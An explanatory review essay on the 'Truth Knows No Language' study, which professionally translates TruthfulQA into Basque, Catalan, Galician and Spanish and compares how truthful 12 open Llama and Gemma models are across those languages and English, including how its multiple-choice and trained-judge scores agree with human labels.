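# Truth Knows No Language: TruthfulQA in Basque, Catalan, Galician and Spanish

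## What TruthfulQA measures and how it was translated

TruthfulQA is a benchmark of questions that test whether a language model repeats common misconceptions. It appeared in English in 2021 and became the usual test of truthfulness, partly because Hugging Face included it in its public leaderboard of open models. *Truth Knows No Language* (Calvo Figueras, Sagarzazu et al., 2025) extends it to Basque, Catalan, Galician and Spanish with a professional translation, and compares 12 open models across these languages and English.

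Most of the seven authors work at HiTZ, the Basque Center for Language Technology at the University of the Basque Country. The others are at Elhuyar, a Basque foundation; CiTIUS, a computing research centre at the University of Santiago de Compostela in Galicia; and Universitat Pompeu Fabra in Barcelona. Calvo Figueras and colleagues posted the paper on arXiv in February 2025 and presented it that July in Vienna at the meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), one of the field's main conferences. They wanted to know whether a model that avoids a common misconception in English also avoids it when asked in another language.

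### The English original

*TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) is built around the difference between two reasons a language model may produce a false statement. The model may have failed to learn a pattern in its training text, such as how to do long multiplication. Or it may have learned the text well, including the false claims in it. If people have written down a superstition thousands of times, training on that text rewards the model for repeating it. Lin and colleagues called this kind of error an imitative falsehood, meaning a false answer that has high likelihood under the training text. They expected larger models to make fewer arithmetic errors but produce more imitative falsehoods.

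The TruthfulQA team wrote all 817 questions themselves, in 38 categories that include health, law, finance and politics. They first drafted questions that some people would get wrong, tested them on OpenAI's GPT-3 and removed the ones it consistently answered correctly, which left 437. Drawing on that experience, they wrote another 380 without testing them on the model. Each question has a set of true reference answers, a set of false ones and a supporting source such as a Wikipedia page. The standard of truth is literal, so a claim that holds only within a tradition such as astrology counts as false. An outside checker who looked at 100 of the questions, each with one true and one false answer, disagreed with the team on 7%.

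TruthfulQA counts an answer as truthful if it asserts nothing false. "I don't know" and "No comment" are therefore truthful, and so is a true remark that misses the point. The rule is defensible, since a model that declines to answer misleads nobody, but it means a model could get a perfect truthfulness score by replying "No comment" to all 817 questions. Lin and colleagues therefore also labeled whether each answer was informative, meaning that it reduced the uncertainty the question raised. Without this second label, a truthfulness score can make a model that avoids the questions look better than it is.

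In 2021 the best model, the largest GPT-3 with a prompt that encouraged truthful answers, was truthful on 58% of the questions, but only 21% of its answers were both truthful and informative. The human figures, 94% and 87%, come from one person who answered 250 randomly chosen questions with internet access and a suggested two minutes for each. They are therefore a better estimate for a careful person with a search engine than for people in general.

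Larger models generally did worse, as Lin and colleagues had expected. The largest model in the open GPT-Neo/J family was 17% less truthful than a model 60 times smaller. To check whether odd wording was the cause, they edited one to three words in some of the questions to turn them into ordinary trivia or common-sense questions. On these, truthfulness rose with size in every family, which suggests that the misconceptions, rather than the phrasing, caused the larger models' lower scores.

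That size trend has since reversed. In 2025, *New improved multiple-choice TruthfulQA* reported that the highest scores now often go to the most capable models, and that the old pattern no longer holds even among base models. A base model has learned only to continue text, while an instruct model is a base model trained further to follow instructions and answer users. The paper expressed less certainty about what a rigorous test with freely written answers would show.

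Calvo Figueras and colleagues tested six base models and their six instruct counterparts, from Meta's Llama 3 and 3.1 and Google's Gemma 2, with 8 to 70 billion parameters. All date from 2024 and are well behind today's best. The models form six pairs of the same version and type but different sizes. In every pair, the larger model had the higher average truthfulness across the five languages when a judge model graded the written answers. The researchers suggest that newer models' extra training after the base stage partly explains why larger models are now more truthful, reversing the earlier pattern. It can't be the full explanation, because the base models show the same result without that training.

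### Earlier translations, and a claim to be first

Other groups had already translated TruthfulQA from English, mostly by machine. The broadest of these efforts, *Towards Multilingual LLM Evaluation for European Languages* (2024), covers 20 languages and used the commercial service DeepL for translation. *Selected Languages are All You Need for Cross-lingual Truthfulness Transfer* (2024) used GPT-4 to translate the questions and answers into eight languages, including Spanish. Three native speakers then voted on each translation and judged 96.4% correct on average. The researchers corrected the errors by hand.

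The Korean translation relied more on people. In *Open Ko-LLM Leaderboard*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2024) used GPT-4 to draft translations of several benchmarks. They had 35 reviewers check the drafts and sent items that needed specialist knowledge to translators who had it. The review of TruthfulQA and two other benchmarks cost 80,000 US dollars.

Calvo Figueras and colleagues acknowledge the machine translations, but their claim that their own dataset is "the first professionally translated version" is false as worded. Bayes, Azime and colleagues (2024) published a human translation into Amharic, Hausa, Northern Sotho, Swahili, Yoruba and Zulu in *Uhura* in December 2024, about two months before the HiTZ paper. They recruited professional translators through Masakhane, a grassroots community of researchers who work on African languages, and a coordinator for each language reviewed the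 results. The test sets range from 778 questions in Zulu to 809 in Yoruba.

The claim seems slightly wrong but made in good faith. The project's code repository, HiTZ's *Multilingual TruthfulQA* (2024), dates from July 2024, so the two teams were probably working at the same time. A narrower claim would be easier to defend, because the HiTZ team set out to have the same questions in every language. The translators for *Uhura* could skip questions they found too difficult or inappropriate, and its six versions do not match item for item.

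### The same questions, or local ones

TruthfulQA includes questions about American law and British slang. *Truth Knows No Language* (Agerri, 2025), a set of slides for an Amsterdam symposium, lists laws of particular countries, very Anglo-American topics and proverbs as awkward to translate. The team was unsure how to translate some of these questions, or whether a translation would be useful.

One option is to localise the questions, replacing the American law with a Spanish one and the British slang with an expression used in Bilbao. *Translation Techniques Revisited* (Molina and Hurtado Albir, 2002) calls this adaptation and gives the example of changing baseball to football for Spanish readers. The other option is to keep the content and change only the language.

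The case for localising is fairly strong, because whether a falsehood is imitative depends on the body of text being imitated. English speakers have often written down their misconceptions about American law, while Galician speakers have presumably written very little about it. A Galician translation of a question about American law may therefore test what a model carries over from English and reveal little about the falsehoods in Galician text. It also misses whatever people in Galicia get wrong about their own laws. Translators working with Bayes and colleagues raised related complaints, flagging questions that presuppose American or British customs and a few that repeat demeaning ideas about Africa. The researchers concluded that translating without regard for cultural relevance misrepresents what speakers of the target languages know.

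But localised questions make languages hard to compare. If a model scored 75% on a set of Catalan questions and 70% on a different set of Basque ones, we couldn't tell whether the gap came from the language or from the Basque questions being harder. The mismatches between the *Uhura* versions were small, but Bayes and colleagues still listed comparability among their limitations because of them.

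Calvo Figueras and colleagues rejected localisation for this reason. They wanted a parallel dataset, one with the same items in every language, because they were asking whether models are equally truthful whatever language the question comes in. They are open about the price, which is that the content stays centred on the United States. (The makers of *VeritasQA*, a set of 353 questions in Spanish, Catalan, Galician and English, avoided the dilemma by leaving out anything that depends on a particular country or a recent event.)

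Some questions cover American topics, such as US law, that are domestic for many English speakers but foreign to most speakers of the other four languages. Any gap between a model's English and Catalan results therefore reflects both how well the model handles Catalan and how much people have written about the topic in each language. Comparisons among the four translations are less affected by this problem, since the United States is about equally foreign to all of them.

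### Rules for awkward items

The same content can be worded in different ways, so the team drew up common rules for all four languages. The team uses terms from Molina and Hurtado Albir, who distinguish the method, which governs a whole text, from the techniques a translator applies to small pieces of it. They also hold that a technique is good or bad only in relation to its purpose. Here the purpose is to make a fair test item, and a translation that does so may read rather oddly.

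Proverbs and misquotations are translated literally. A translator of novels would normally use an established equivalent. For example, Molina and Hurtado Albir note that the English "as like as two peas" becomes "as like as two drops of water" in Spanish. Most of the proverbs in TruthfulQA had no such equivalent. Literal translation keeps the items parallel across languages, but it may weaken the test, because a saying that nobody has ever used in Basque isn't familiar enough to draw a model towards the false answer. However, when Lin and colleagues paraphrased their questions in 2021, the truthfulness scores did not change substantially, so the idea seems to matter more than the exact words. They ran that experiment only in English.

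Other questions concern words that people wrongly take for acronyms. For these, the translators kept the English word in the question and made clear that the question was about English. In the answers, they kept the supposed English expansion and added a translation in brackets. As an invented example that is not in the benchmark, suppose many people believed that the English word "kite" was short for "Kept In The Ether", and a question asked what it stood for. The Spanish word for a kite is *cometa*, whose letters do not spell out that phrase or any translation of it, so the false answer would make no sense if the question used *cometa*. The Spanish question therefore asks about the English word *kite*, and the false answer reads "Kept In The Ether (mantenida en el éter)". This preserves the misconception but changes the item slightly, since a model now has to handle a question in one language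 about the spelling of a word in another.

The translators used the established equivalent of a fictional name if there was one, and otherwise borrowed the name unchanged. Borrowing was more common in Basque, Catalan and Galician, because publishers and broadcasters have translated less into them. Sometimes the translators borrowed the Spanish name instead of the English one, because speakers of these languages know the character better by it. That seems right for human readers, but it means that a model's answer to a Basque question may depend on what it learned from Spanish text. Agerri describes a slightly different order, in which the translators turned first to the Spanish name and then to a literal translation when there was no established equivalent.

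The translators usually replaced other culture-bound terms that had no accepted translation with more general ones. To take an invented example, an American "tailgate party" would become a party before a match. This rule most deserves scrutiny because it can change the facts of a question. In one item, the translators replaced the nickname for believers in one sort of conspiracy theory with the general term for conspiracy theorists. The reference answers were written about the narrower group, so they may not be true of conspiracy theorists in general.

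### Four languages and an open release

Spanish, Catalan and Galician are closely related Romance languages with similar grammar, but models have seen far more Spanish text than Catalan or Galician. If truthfulness drops from Spanish to Galician, the amount of training text is therefore a more likely explanation than the structure of the language. Basque has no known relatives and is agglutinative, meaning that speakers build words by adding one ending after another. It also has the least text of the five languages, counting English. A low score in Basque could come from its structure or from the shortage of text, and comparing these four languages is not enough to determine which.

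HiTZ has released the dataset, judge models, code and experimental results. The code repository is licensed under Apache 2.0, which permits commercial use, and Calvo Figueras and colleagues describe the datasets and models as openly licensed. The *Uhura* datasets, by comparison, are free for non-commercial use only.

Open release lets anyone check the translations or rerun the tests, but the questions and answers could also end up in the training text of later models, whose scores would then partly reflect memory. Park and colleagues kept their Korean test sets private to prevent this, and found that at most 0.03% of their TruthfulQA items overlapped with any of three popular Korean training datasets.

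## Multiple choice or a trained judge: which score agrees with people

Researchers can score a model on TruthfulQA automatically in two ways. They can compare the probabilities the model assigns to prewritten answers, or they can let it write its own answer and have a second model, the judge, label that answer. Calvo Figueras and colleagues used both. To find out which to trust, they also had people label a sample of answers and measured how closely each method agreed with the human labels.

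### The human labels

The sample covered four models: the instruct versions of Gemma 2 27B, Llama 3 70B and Llama 3 8B, and the base version of Llama 3 70B. (The number before the B is the model's size in billions of parameters.) The sample used the same 100 questions for every model and language, which gave 400 answers per language and 2,000 in all. Evaluators labeled each answer as truthful or not, and as informative or not.

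Lin and colleagues had graded answers from 0 to 1. The HiTZ team used yes-or-no labels instead, with "no" for anything that would have scored below 0.5. For long answers, which instruct models often write, the team added a rule that evaluators had to fact-check any claims or statistics not in the reference answers. This makes the human labels fairly strict, because an answer can correct the misconception and still fail because of an invented percentage.

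Evaluators can disagree too, so in each language two people labeled the same 50 additional answers.

### How MC2 works

The multiple-choice score is called MC2. For each question, the software takes every reference answer, true or false, and calculates the probability that the model would continue the question with exactly those words. The score is then:

MC2 = total probability of the true answers ÷ total probability of all the reference answers

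In an invented example, a model gives a question's two true answers probabilities of 0.02 and 0.01, and its two false answers 0.04 and 0.01. The true answers' probabilities add up to 0.03 and all four add up to 0.08, so the question's score is 0.03 / 0.08 = 0.375. The benchmark score is the average over all questions.

This calculation doesn't use what the model would actually write. In the example, the four reference answers account for only 8% of the probability. The other 92% belongs to answers outside the reference set, and the score is the same whether those are mostly true or mostly false.

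The reference answers also affect the score. A model that assigned them all the same probability would score the proportion that are true, which varies from question to question. Length matters too, because the probability of a sentence is the product of the probabilities of its parts. A short answer therefore usually gets a higher probability than a long one and can dominate the total.

The team ran MC2 with the usual software, LM Evaluation Harness. They put six sample questions and answers, translated into the language of the test, before each test question. For instruct models, they formatted these samples as a chat.

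### How the judges learned to grade

Lin and colleagues made the first TruthfulQA judge in 2021 by training a GPT-3 model on questions, answers and true-or-false labels. About 6,900 of the answers were reference answers, and about 15,500 were model answers that people had labeled. The training data included every question in the benchmark, because the judge only had to grade new answers to those same questions.

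By early February 2024, OpenAI had withdrawn the underlying model. Ai2, the Allen Institute for AI, trained a replacement from Meta's Llama 2 7B, using only English data. Ai2 warns that the replacement may fail on questions outside TruthfulQA.

Calvo Figueras and colleagues tested this replacement and trained new judges from Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. They trained some on the English labels alone and others on the English labels plus machine translations of the same data into the four other languages.

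### Agreement with people

The simplest measure of agreement is the percentage of answers on which a judge and a person give the same label. It can be very misleading when one label is much more common. For example, Lin and colleagues found that labeling every answer false would have matched people on 80% of the largest GPT-3's answers, because most of them were false. The HiTZ team therefore used Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance:

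kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose a person and a judge label 100 answers. They both call 60 truthful and 27 untruthful. Of the other 13, the person alone calls 6 truthful and the judge alone calls 7 truthful. Observed agreement is 0.87. The person calls 66 answers truthful in total and the judge 67, so by chance they would agree on 0.66 × 0.67 + 0.34 × 0.33, or about 0.55 of the answers. Kappa is (0.87 − 0.55) / (1 − 0.55), or about 0.71, on a scale where 1 is full agreement and 0 is agreement no better than chance.

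These are the kappas between each judge and the human truthfulness labels:

| Judge | Training labels | English | Spanish | Catalan | Galician | Basque |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B (Ai2) | English | 0.71 | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.56 | 0.20 |
| Gemma 2 9B base | English | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.46 |
| Gemma 2 9B base | All five languages | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.62 | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| Gemma 2 9B instruct | English | 0.68 | 0.61 | 0.60 | 0.64 | 0.48 |
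| Gemma 2 9B instruct | All five languages | 0.74 | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.60 |
| Llama 3.1 8B instruct | All five languages | 0.71 | 0.69 | 0.70 | 0.71 | 0.60 |

The best judge was Gemma 2 9B instruct trained on all five languages, and the team made it their main one. The older Llama 2 judge nearly matches it in English but is close to useless in Basque. Training on translated data raised the Gemma instruct judge's agreement with people in every language, including English, with a gain of 0.12 in Basque.

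MC2 agreed with people much less than the main judge did, and less than even the Gemma instruct judge trained only on English labels. The comparison may understate MC2's agreement, though. Kappa requires yes-or-no labels and MC2 is a fraction, so it needs a cut-off above which an answer counts as truthful. The paper's description of the comparison doesn't give one, and a badly placed cut-off would lower MC2's kappa even if its scores ranked the answers sensibly.

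The main judge agreed with people about as well as people agreed with each other. This is encouraging but imprecise, because agreement between people was measured on 50 answers per language. With the proportions in the invented example, the margin of error on kappa would be about 0.21 for 50 answers and 0.07 for 400. The true margin for the 400 is probably wider, because they cover only 100 questions.

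### The case for multiple choice, and its shortcuts

MC2 is easy to run because the model doesn't have to write anything and nobody has to train or maintain a judge. The same model also gets the same score every time. Scores from a trained judge can't be repeated once the judge is withdrawn, as the original GPT-3 judge was.

MC2 also ranked models better than its low kappa suggests. Averaged over the five languages, MC2 and the judge put the six instruct models in the same order, so MC2 would have been enough to identify the most truthful of the six. Differences between models are harder to see with MC2, though, because the gap between the best and worst was 8 points under MC2 and 20 under the judge.

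Critics of multiple choice have mostly objected that models can use shortcuts to find the right answers. Alex Turner and Mark Kurzeja studied 256 questions from MC1, a version with one true answer among several false ones. With the questions hidden, they ruled out any option that implied another and picked the odd one out. A decision tree built on these two rules could in theory answer 79.6% correctly, against 22.4% for random guessing. When a language model applied the rules, it got about two thirds right.

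TruthfulQA's creators responded with a binary version, which pairs one true answer with one false answer, and they now recommend it over MC1 and MC2. They doubted that models had used the shortcuts much, because nearly all models scored higher on the binary version, which has no extra options to exploit.

Turner's rules don't affect MC2 as the HiTZ team computed it. Applying them requires seeing the options side by side, and here the software scored each reference answer separately. The rules are a problem when people show a model the whole list and ask it to choose.

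The binary version has shortcuts too. In *Judging by the Cover*, Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues (2026) trained a simple classifier on six surface features of the answers, such as length, hedging and the number of negations. Without the questions, it picked out true answers with 68.9% accuracy, compared with 50% by chance. Negation was the main clue, which they note is partly unavoidable because the right response to a misconception is often "no". They released a subset of 476 of the 790 pairs in which the same features barely separate true answers from false ones.

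Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, trained a small language model on the answer pairs, again without the questions. It scored higher, at 83% on pairs it had not seen. Some of that score probably comes from knowledge, since a model can recognize a familiar myth without seeing the question.

Surface cues could affect MC2. A model that tends to begin its answers with "no" will give more probability to true answers that begin the same way, whether or not it has learned the facts. Translation would usually keep the negation, so the cue should appear in all five languages. Namjoo and colleagues audited the binary version, not MC2, so the size of this effect is unclear.

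I think the shortcuts are a weaker objection to MC2 than the fact that it doesn't score what the model writes. Chandak and colleagues tested a similar method on mathematics problems, taking the option with the highest probability as the model's answer. Its agreement with a check of the model's written solutions was only 0.07 on Scott's pi, a statistic closely related to kappa. Mathematics is an extreme case, because models often need to write out their working before they get the answer right, but it shows how much the two kinds of test can disagree.

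### How far to trust the judge

The team chose its main judge by comparing six candidates with the human labels, then reported agreement with those same labels as evidence for the method. This tends to overstate the chosen judge's agreement, since part of its lead may be luck. The effect is probably small, because the Llama 3.1 judge came within 0.05 of the chosen judge in every language and tied with it in Basque.

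A bigger limitation is that the judges were trained on TruthfulQA's own questions and reference answers. That is reasonable for grading new answers to those questions, but the kappas don't measure how well the judges would grade answers to new questions, such as ones about Basque law.

Training judges for informativeness mostly failed. The best judge reached a kappa of 0.78 on the base model's answers, but agreement was very low on instruct models' answers, and many judges found no uninformative answers. Calvo Figueras and colleagues suggest that there were hardly any to find, which their human labels only partly support. People marked 113 of the 1,500 instruct answers as uninformative, including 17 of the 100 that Llama 3 8B gave in Galician.

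When one label is rare, kappa can be low even if agreement is high. A judge that called all 1,500 answers informative would agree with people on 92% of them and still have a kappa of 0. The training data may also contribute to the low kappa. Lin and colleagues found that their judges struggled with answers of several sentences, which were scarce in the training data, and had a strong tendency to call longer answers informative. Instruct models write many such answers. The team ended up using its informativeness judge only for base models.

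The judge also gives higher truthfulness scores than people do. In English, the judge rated Gemma 2 27B instruct truthful on 84% of all 817 questions, while people rated the model truthful on 73% of the 100 they graded. Sampling error could move the human figure by about 9 points either way, so this gap alone isn't decisive. But the judge's score is higher in 18 of the 20 combinations of model and language that people graded, and it averages 5.6 points higher across all 20.

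There are two obvious explanations. The 100 questions may be harder than the rest, which would lower the human scores for every model. Or the judge may be too lenient, perhaps because it misses false details in long answers that evaluators had to fact-check. Chandak and colleagues found leniency in other judges. When strong models graded answers without a reference answer, over 80% of their errors were wrong answers marked as right. Computing the judge's scores on the same 100 questions would show which explanation is right. HiTZ has released the script that compares the judges with the human labels, so outsiders should be able to do this.

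Until then, the judge's percentages are best used to compare models rather than to estimate how often each one answers truthfully. Its ranking looks sound, since it puts the four models in the same order as people do when scores are averaged over the five languages.

A judge made from Gemma might also favor Gemma models, so the team compared it with a judge made from Llama 3.1. Across eight models, the two judges' average scores differ by at most 2 points, and the Llama judge gives slightly higher scores to both families. The second judge is Llama 3.1 8B in the paper's text but 70B in the results table. The table is probably wrong, since the team reports kappas for the 8B judge and not the 70B.

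This is good evidence against favoritism. It can't rule out errors that the two judges share, because both learned from the same labels.

### Judges in other languages

Research on multilingual judges gives more reason for caution, although some of the findings are less worrying than they sound. *How Reliable is Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge?* (Fu and Liu, 2025) tested five general-purpose models as judges on five tasks covering 25 languages. It measured whether each judge gave the same verdict when shown the same correct answer in several languages. The average agreement (Fleiss' kappa, for more than two raters) was about 0.3, and consistency was worst in low-resource languages. Neither larger size nor multilingual training reliably improved consistency.

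These figures are not comparable with the HiTZ team's 0.60 to 0.75 because Fu and Liu measured a judge's consistency with itself, not its agreement with people. *When Languages Disagree* (2026) points out that a judge can be consistent across languages and still be systematically wrong. Also, because every answer was correct, kappa could again be low even when the judge was accurate. On one task, GPT-3.5 gave the right verdict 98% of the time but had a kappa of only 0.14.

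The practical lesson is to check a judge against people in each language. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reviewed 33 papers that used judges. Ten did not compare their judges with human or other trusted labels, and some of the others did so only in English, where it was least needed. Nearly half used judges from a single model family. The HiTZ study is unusually careful by these standards, with human labels in all five languages and judges from two families. It falls short of the review's advice mainly because it gives no margins of error for its kappas.

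The judge needs the most scrutiny in Basque. *Parameter-Efficient Adaptation of Large Language Models to a Low-Resource Agglutinative Language* (2026) studied Bashkir, a low-resource language of Russia that is agglutinative like Basque, and found that general-purpose judges sometimes ranked models differently from native speakers. The parallel is loose because that study concerned the quality of the language rather than truthfulness, and its judges had no special training.

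If a judge's errors differ between languages, its scores can show a false gap between those languages or hide a real one. The judge in *Disentangling Question, Response, and Verifier Languages in Multilingual P(True) Self-Evaluation* (Yeom, Sok and colleagues, 2026) agreed reasonably well with human reviewers overall, with a kappa of 0.60, but passed far too many wrong answers on a multiple-choice test. Its labels would have given an accuracy gap of 4 percentage points between English and Hindi questions, whereas matching the chosen options against the answer key gave a gap of 20.

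The distortion is smaller in the HiTZ data. Averaged over the four models that people graded, the judge's scores are 4 to 7 points above the human ones in every language, so its apparent leniency has little effect on comparisons between languages. The gap varies more for individual models in Basque, where the judge's score is 13 points above the human one for Llama 3 8B instruct and 6 points below it for the Llama 3 70B base model.

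## How much truthfulness differs between languages

Calvo Figueras and colleagues tested 12 models: the base and instruct versions of Llama 3 and Llama 3.1 with 8 and 70 billion parameters, and of Gemma 2 with 9 and 27 billion. In the abstract, they describe the differences between languages as "smaller than anticipated". That fits some of the comparisons, but the gap between English and Basque is large.

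### The gap in instruct models

Instruct models matter most here, because they are the kind that people normally talk to. This table shows the percentage of their answers that the judge labeled truthful:

| Instruct model | English | Spanish | Catalan | Galician | Basque | English minus Basque |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 27B | 84.0 | 82.4 | 78.0 | 77.8 | 73.1 | 10.9 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 82.9 | 80.2 | 78.2 | 76.7 | 68.1 | 14.8 |
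| Llama 3 70B | 75.9 | 71.7 | 69.2 | 68.7 | 51.7 | 24.2 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 79.1 | 66.2 | 62.7 | 66.0 | 49.8 | 29.3 |
| Llama 3 8B | 66.2 | 66.3 | 65.5 | 57.9 | 47.4 | 18.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 71.0 | 66.2 | 61.2 | 55.6 | 40.6 | 30.4 |
| Average | 76.5 | 72.2 | 69.1 | 67.1 | 55.1 | 21.4 |

On average, 44.9% of the Basque answers were untruthful, almost twice the 23.5% in English. The team calls the differences between languages "smaller than anticipated" but doesn't say how large a gap it had anticipated, and elsewhere in the paper it describes performance in Basque as "substantially lower". The first description fits the Romance languages better, since they scored 4 to 9 points below English.

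All six models score lowest in Basque. The order of the other languages is less certain, since each score has a margin of error of about 3 points and some differences are smaller than that.

The people who graded a sample of 100 questions found a similar gap. These are the percentages they labeled truthful:

| Model | English | Spanish | Catalan | Galician | Basque | English minus Basque |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
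| Gemma 2 27B instruct | 73 | 73 | 71 | 72 | 62 | 11 |
| Llama 3 70B instruct | 67 | 70 | 62 | 58 | 48 | 19 |
| Llama 3 8B instruct | 67 | 61 | 63 | 51 | 34 | 33 |
| Llama 3 70B base | 36 | 58 | 58 | 60 | 54 | −18 |

In the human evaluation, the three instruct models average 69% in English and 48% in Basque. The gap is 21 points, compared with 18 in the judge's scores for the same models, so the judge doesn't seem to have exaggerated it. The human figures for individual models are rough, because the difference between two percentages from 100 questions has a margin of error of up to about 13 points.

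Labeling answers only as truthful or not also misses some of the difference in quality between languages. Gemma 2 27B, the best model overall, gave longer and better-explained answers in English than in the other languages. Its English answer to a question about the source of a quotation included a caveat that the usual attribution was unproven, while its Spanish answer only named the writer.

MC2 shows a much smaller gap. Instruct models average between 57 and 58 in English and the three Romance languages, and 51.7 in Basque. Judging by MC2 alone, only Basque would seem to have a problem. The judge's scores are more believable here because they agree better with human judgments.

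When the paper averages all 12 models, the gap between English and the Romance languages almost disappears. The judge's average scores are 61.4 in English, 61.9 in Spanish, 59.6 in Catalan, 60.6 in Galician and 48.6 in Basque. The gap is small because averaging mostly cancels opposite differences in the instruct and base models. Instruct models are 9.4 points more truthful in English than in Galician, while base models are 7.8 points less truthful in English.

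### Why base models look more truthful outside English

Base models decline to answer more often in Spanish, Catalan and Galician than in English or Basque. Calvo Figueras and colleagues conclude that these refusals inflated the base models' scores in the three Romance languages, because refusals count as truthful.

They don't report how many answers were both truthful and informative, but their figures are enough to calculate a minimum. Suppose that 52 of 100 answers are truthful and 81 are informative. The other 19 are uninformative, and at most 19 of the truthful answers can be among them. At least 33 answers must therefore be both. In general:

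share that is both ≥ truthful % + informative % − 100

The first two rows below are the paper's averages for the six base models, and the last two follow from them:

| Base models, average % | English | Spanish | Catalan | Galician | Basque |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truthful | 46.3 | 51.7 | 50.0 | 54.1 | 42.1 |
| Informative | 94.0 | 81.3 | 85.1 | 81.6 | 93.5 |
| Both, at least | 40.3 | 33.0 | 35.1 | 35.7 | 35.6 |
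| Truthful among informative answers, at least | 42.9 | 40.6 | 41.2 | 43.8 | 38.1 |

The minimum is exact if every uninformative answer is truthful. This is probably close to true, because refusals count as truthful by rule. But a model can also misunderstand a question and give an answer that is both false and irrelevant, which would make the real figures higher than the minimum.

On this estimate, English is ahead again, by about 5 to 7 points. But when base models did answer, they were about as truthful in Spanish, Catalan and Galician as in English (last row). Most of the English advantage over those languages therefore comes from the models answering more often in English. The comparison is imperfect, since the models may have declined different questions in each language.

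It isn't clear why the Romance languages drew more refusals. The team's prompt includes a nonsense question answered with a refusal, which base models could copy, but the prompt was the same in all five languages.

Refusals also can't explain why the Llama 3 70B base model, oddly, scored higher in Basque than in English, since it rarely declined to answer in either language. The judge scored it at 48.2% in Basque and 44.2% in English, and the human graders scored it at 54% and 36%. By the human labels, at least 45% of its Basque answers were both truthful and informative, compared with at most 36% of its English answers.

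One possible explanation is that the model's training data contained many more misconceptions in English, so it had more of them to repeat. The base models' average MC2 scores, 49.9 in Basque and 45.2 in English, fit this explanation. But a model that could barely tell true Basque answers from false ones might also score around 50. And the judge rated the other five base models less truthful in Basque than in English, although the difference for Llama 3.1 70B was only 1 point.

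Calvo Figueras and colleagues say the base models generally had low truthfulness in Basque because they repeated common misconceptions, and describe a question on which every model repeated the same myth. They also report that several base models had trouble understanding Basque questions. Some false answers may therefore come from misunderstanding the question rather than repeating a misconception, and the scores don't separate the two.

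### Model size, family and version

The larger model in each of the six pairs had the higher average. In the judge's scores, it was ahead in 27 of the 30 single-language comparisons and tied in one, Llama 3.1 instruct in Spanish. In the other two, the smaller Gemma 2 instruct model was ahead by 0.2 points in Catalan, and the smaller Gemma 2 base model was ahead by 5.2 points in Galician.

Refusals may explain the Galician exception. The smaller Gemma 2 base model gave informative answers to 82.6% of the questions, and the larger one to 90.7%. At least 38.4% of the larger model's answers were both truthful and informative, compared with at least 35.5% of the smaller model's.

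*VeritasQA* did not find that larger models did better. Calvo Figueras and colleagues suggest that the results differ because their own study tested larger models.

Model family mattered more than size. Gemma 2 9B instruct averaged 77.2% across the five languages, about 10 points more than the best 70B Llama. The difference was greatest in Basque, where even the smaller Gemma was 16 points ahead of every Llama model.

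Both Llama 3.1 instruct models were more truthful than their Llama 3 counterparts in English, by 3.2 points for the 70B and 4.8 for the 8B, but less truthful in Basque, Catalan, Galician and Spanish, by up to 6.8 points. Some of these eight differences are too small to mean much individually, but all of them are drops. An improvement in English may therefore not carry over for Catalan or Basque users.

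### Is the amount of training text to blame?

Calvo Figueras and colleagues see a correlation between how much text is available in a language and how truthful models are in it. The ranking of the instruct models' average scores fits this correlation, with English highest and Basque lowest, but the sizes of the drops fit it less well.

Meta's and Google's training text isn't public, but large open collections of web text give a rough idea of how much exists. Oepen, Arefev and colleagues (2025), in *HPLT 3.0*, counted tokens, the words and word fragments that models process. *FineWeb2* (2025) is a separate collection that counts whole words:

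| Language | Tokens in HPLT 3.0 (billions) | Words in FineWeb2 (billions) | Instruct models' average truthfulness (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 658 | 261.5 | 72.2 |
| Catalan | 22 | 8.3 | 69.1 |
| Galician | 3.1 | 1.2 | 67.1 |
| Basque | 3.2 | 0.7 | 55.1 |

Measured in tokens, Catalan has one-thirtieth as much text as Spanish, but its truthfulness score is only 3 points lower. Galician has about one-seventh as much text as Catalan and scores 2 points lower than Catalan. Basque has about as much text as Galician but scores 12 points lower.

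Basque has less text than Galician in one collection but not in the other, partly because the two count text differently. Each Basque word carries more meaning, so a word count makes the amount of Basque text look small. A token count can make it look large if the software splits Basque words into more pieces. File size falls between the two measures, and by that measure *FineWeb2* has about 1.5 times as much Galician as Basque. A difference of that size seems unlikely to account for 12 points when a thirtyfold difference comes with a drop of only 3.

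A more likely explanation is that Galician benefits from its similarity to Spanish and Portuguese. A model trained on a lot of text in those languages has already learned much of Galician's vocabulary and grammar, whereas Basque has no known relatives. But the way Basque forms words could also matter, and five languages are too few to separate these causes.

Finnish would be a useful comparison because, like Basque, it is agglutinative and unrelated to English or Spanish, but Oepen and colleagues collected 73 billion tokens of it, more than 20 times as many as for Basque. If models were nearly as truthful in Finnish as in Catalan, the shortage of text would look like the main reason they are less truthful in Basque.

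The developer's choices also affect the gap between languages. Truthfulness is 4.7 points lower in Basque than in Galician for Gemma 2 27B instruct, and 17 points lower for Llama 3 70B instruct. Both models were tested on the same questions in the same languages, so neither the structure of Basque nor the amount of Basque text in the world can explain why Llama's gap is larger.

### Filipino and six African languages

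In other translations of TruthfulQA, the gap ranges from zero to more than 30 points. *KatotohananQA* (Nery, Catignas and Tiam-Lee, 2025) is a Filipino translation of the 790 questions in the binary version, which asks models to choose between one true and one false answer. The questions were translated with Google Translate, and native speakers checked every item. Seven proprietary models, all available for free, averaged 94.7% in English and 83.9% in Filipino.

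Two models account for much of the 11-point gap. DeepSeek V3 fell from 84.7% in English to 57.2% in Filipino, and Gemini 2.5 Flash fell from 94.7% to 68.5%. The other five dropped by an average of 4.5 points, and GPT-5 scored 97.7% in both languages. Across all seven models, 670 answers were right only in English and 70 only in Filipino.

The largest drops need some caution because Nery and colleagues took the first letter of each reply as the model's choice. If a model ignored the instruction to reply with a letter and wrote a sentence beginning with *Ang*, a very common opening word in Filipino, the software would have counted it as option A. DeepSeek V3's score is close to the 50% expected from guessing, so it is worth checking how many of its replies had this problem.

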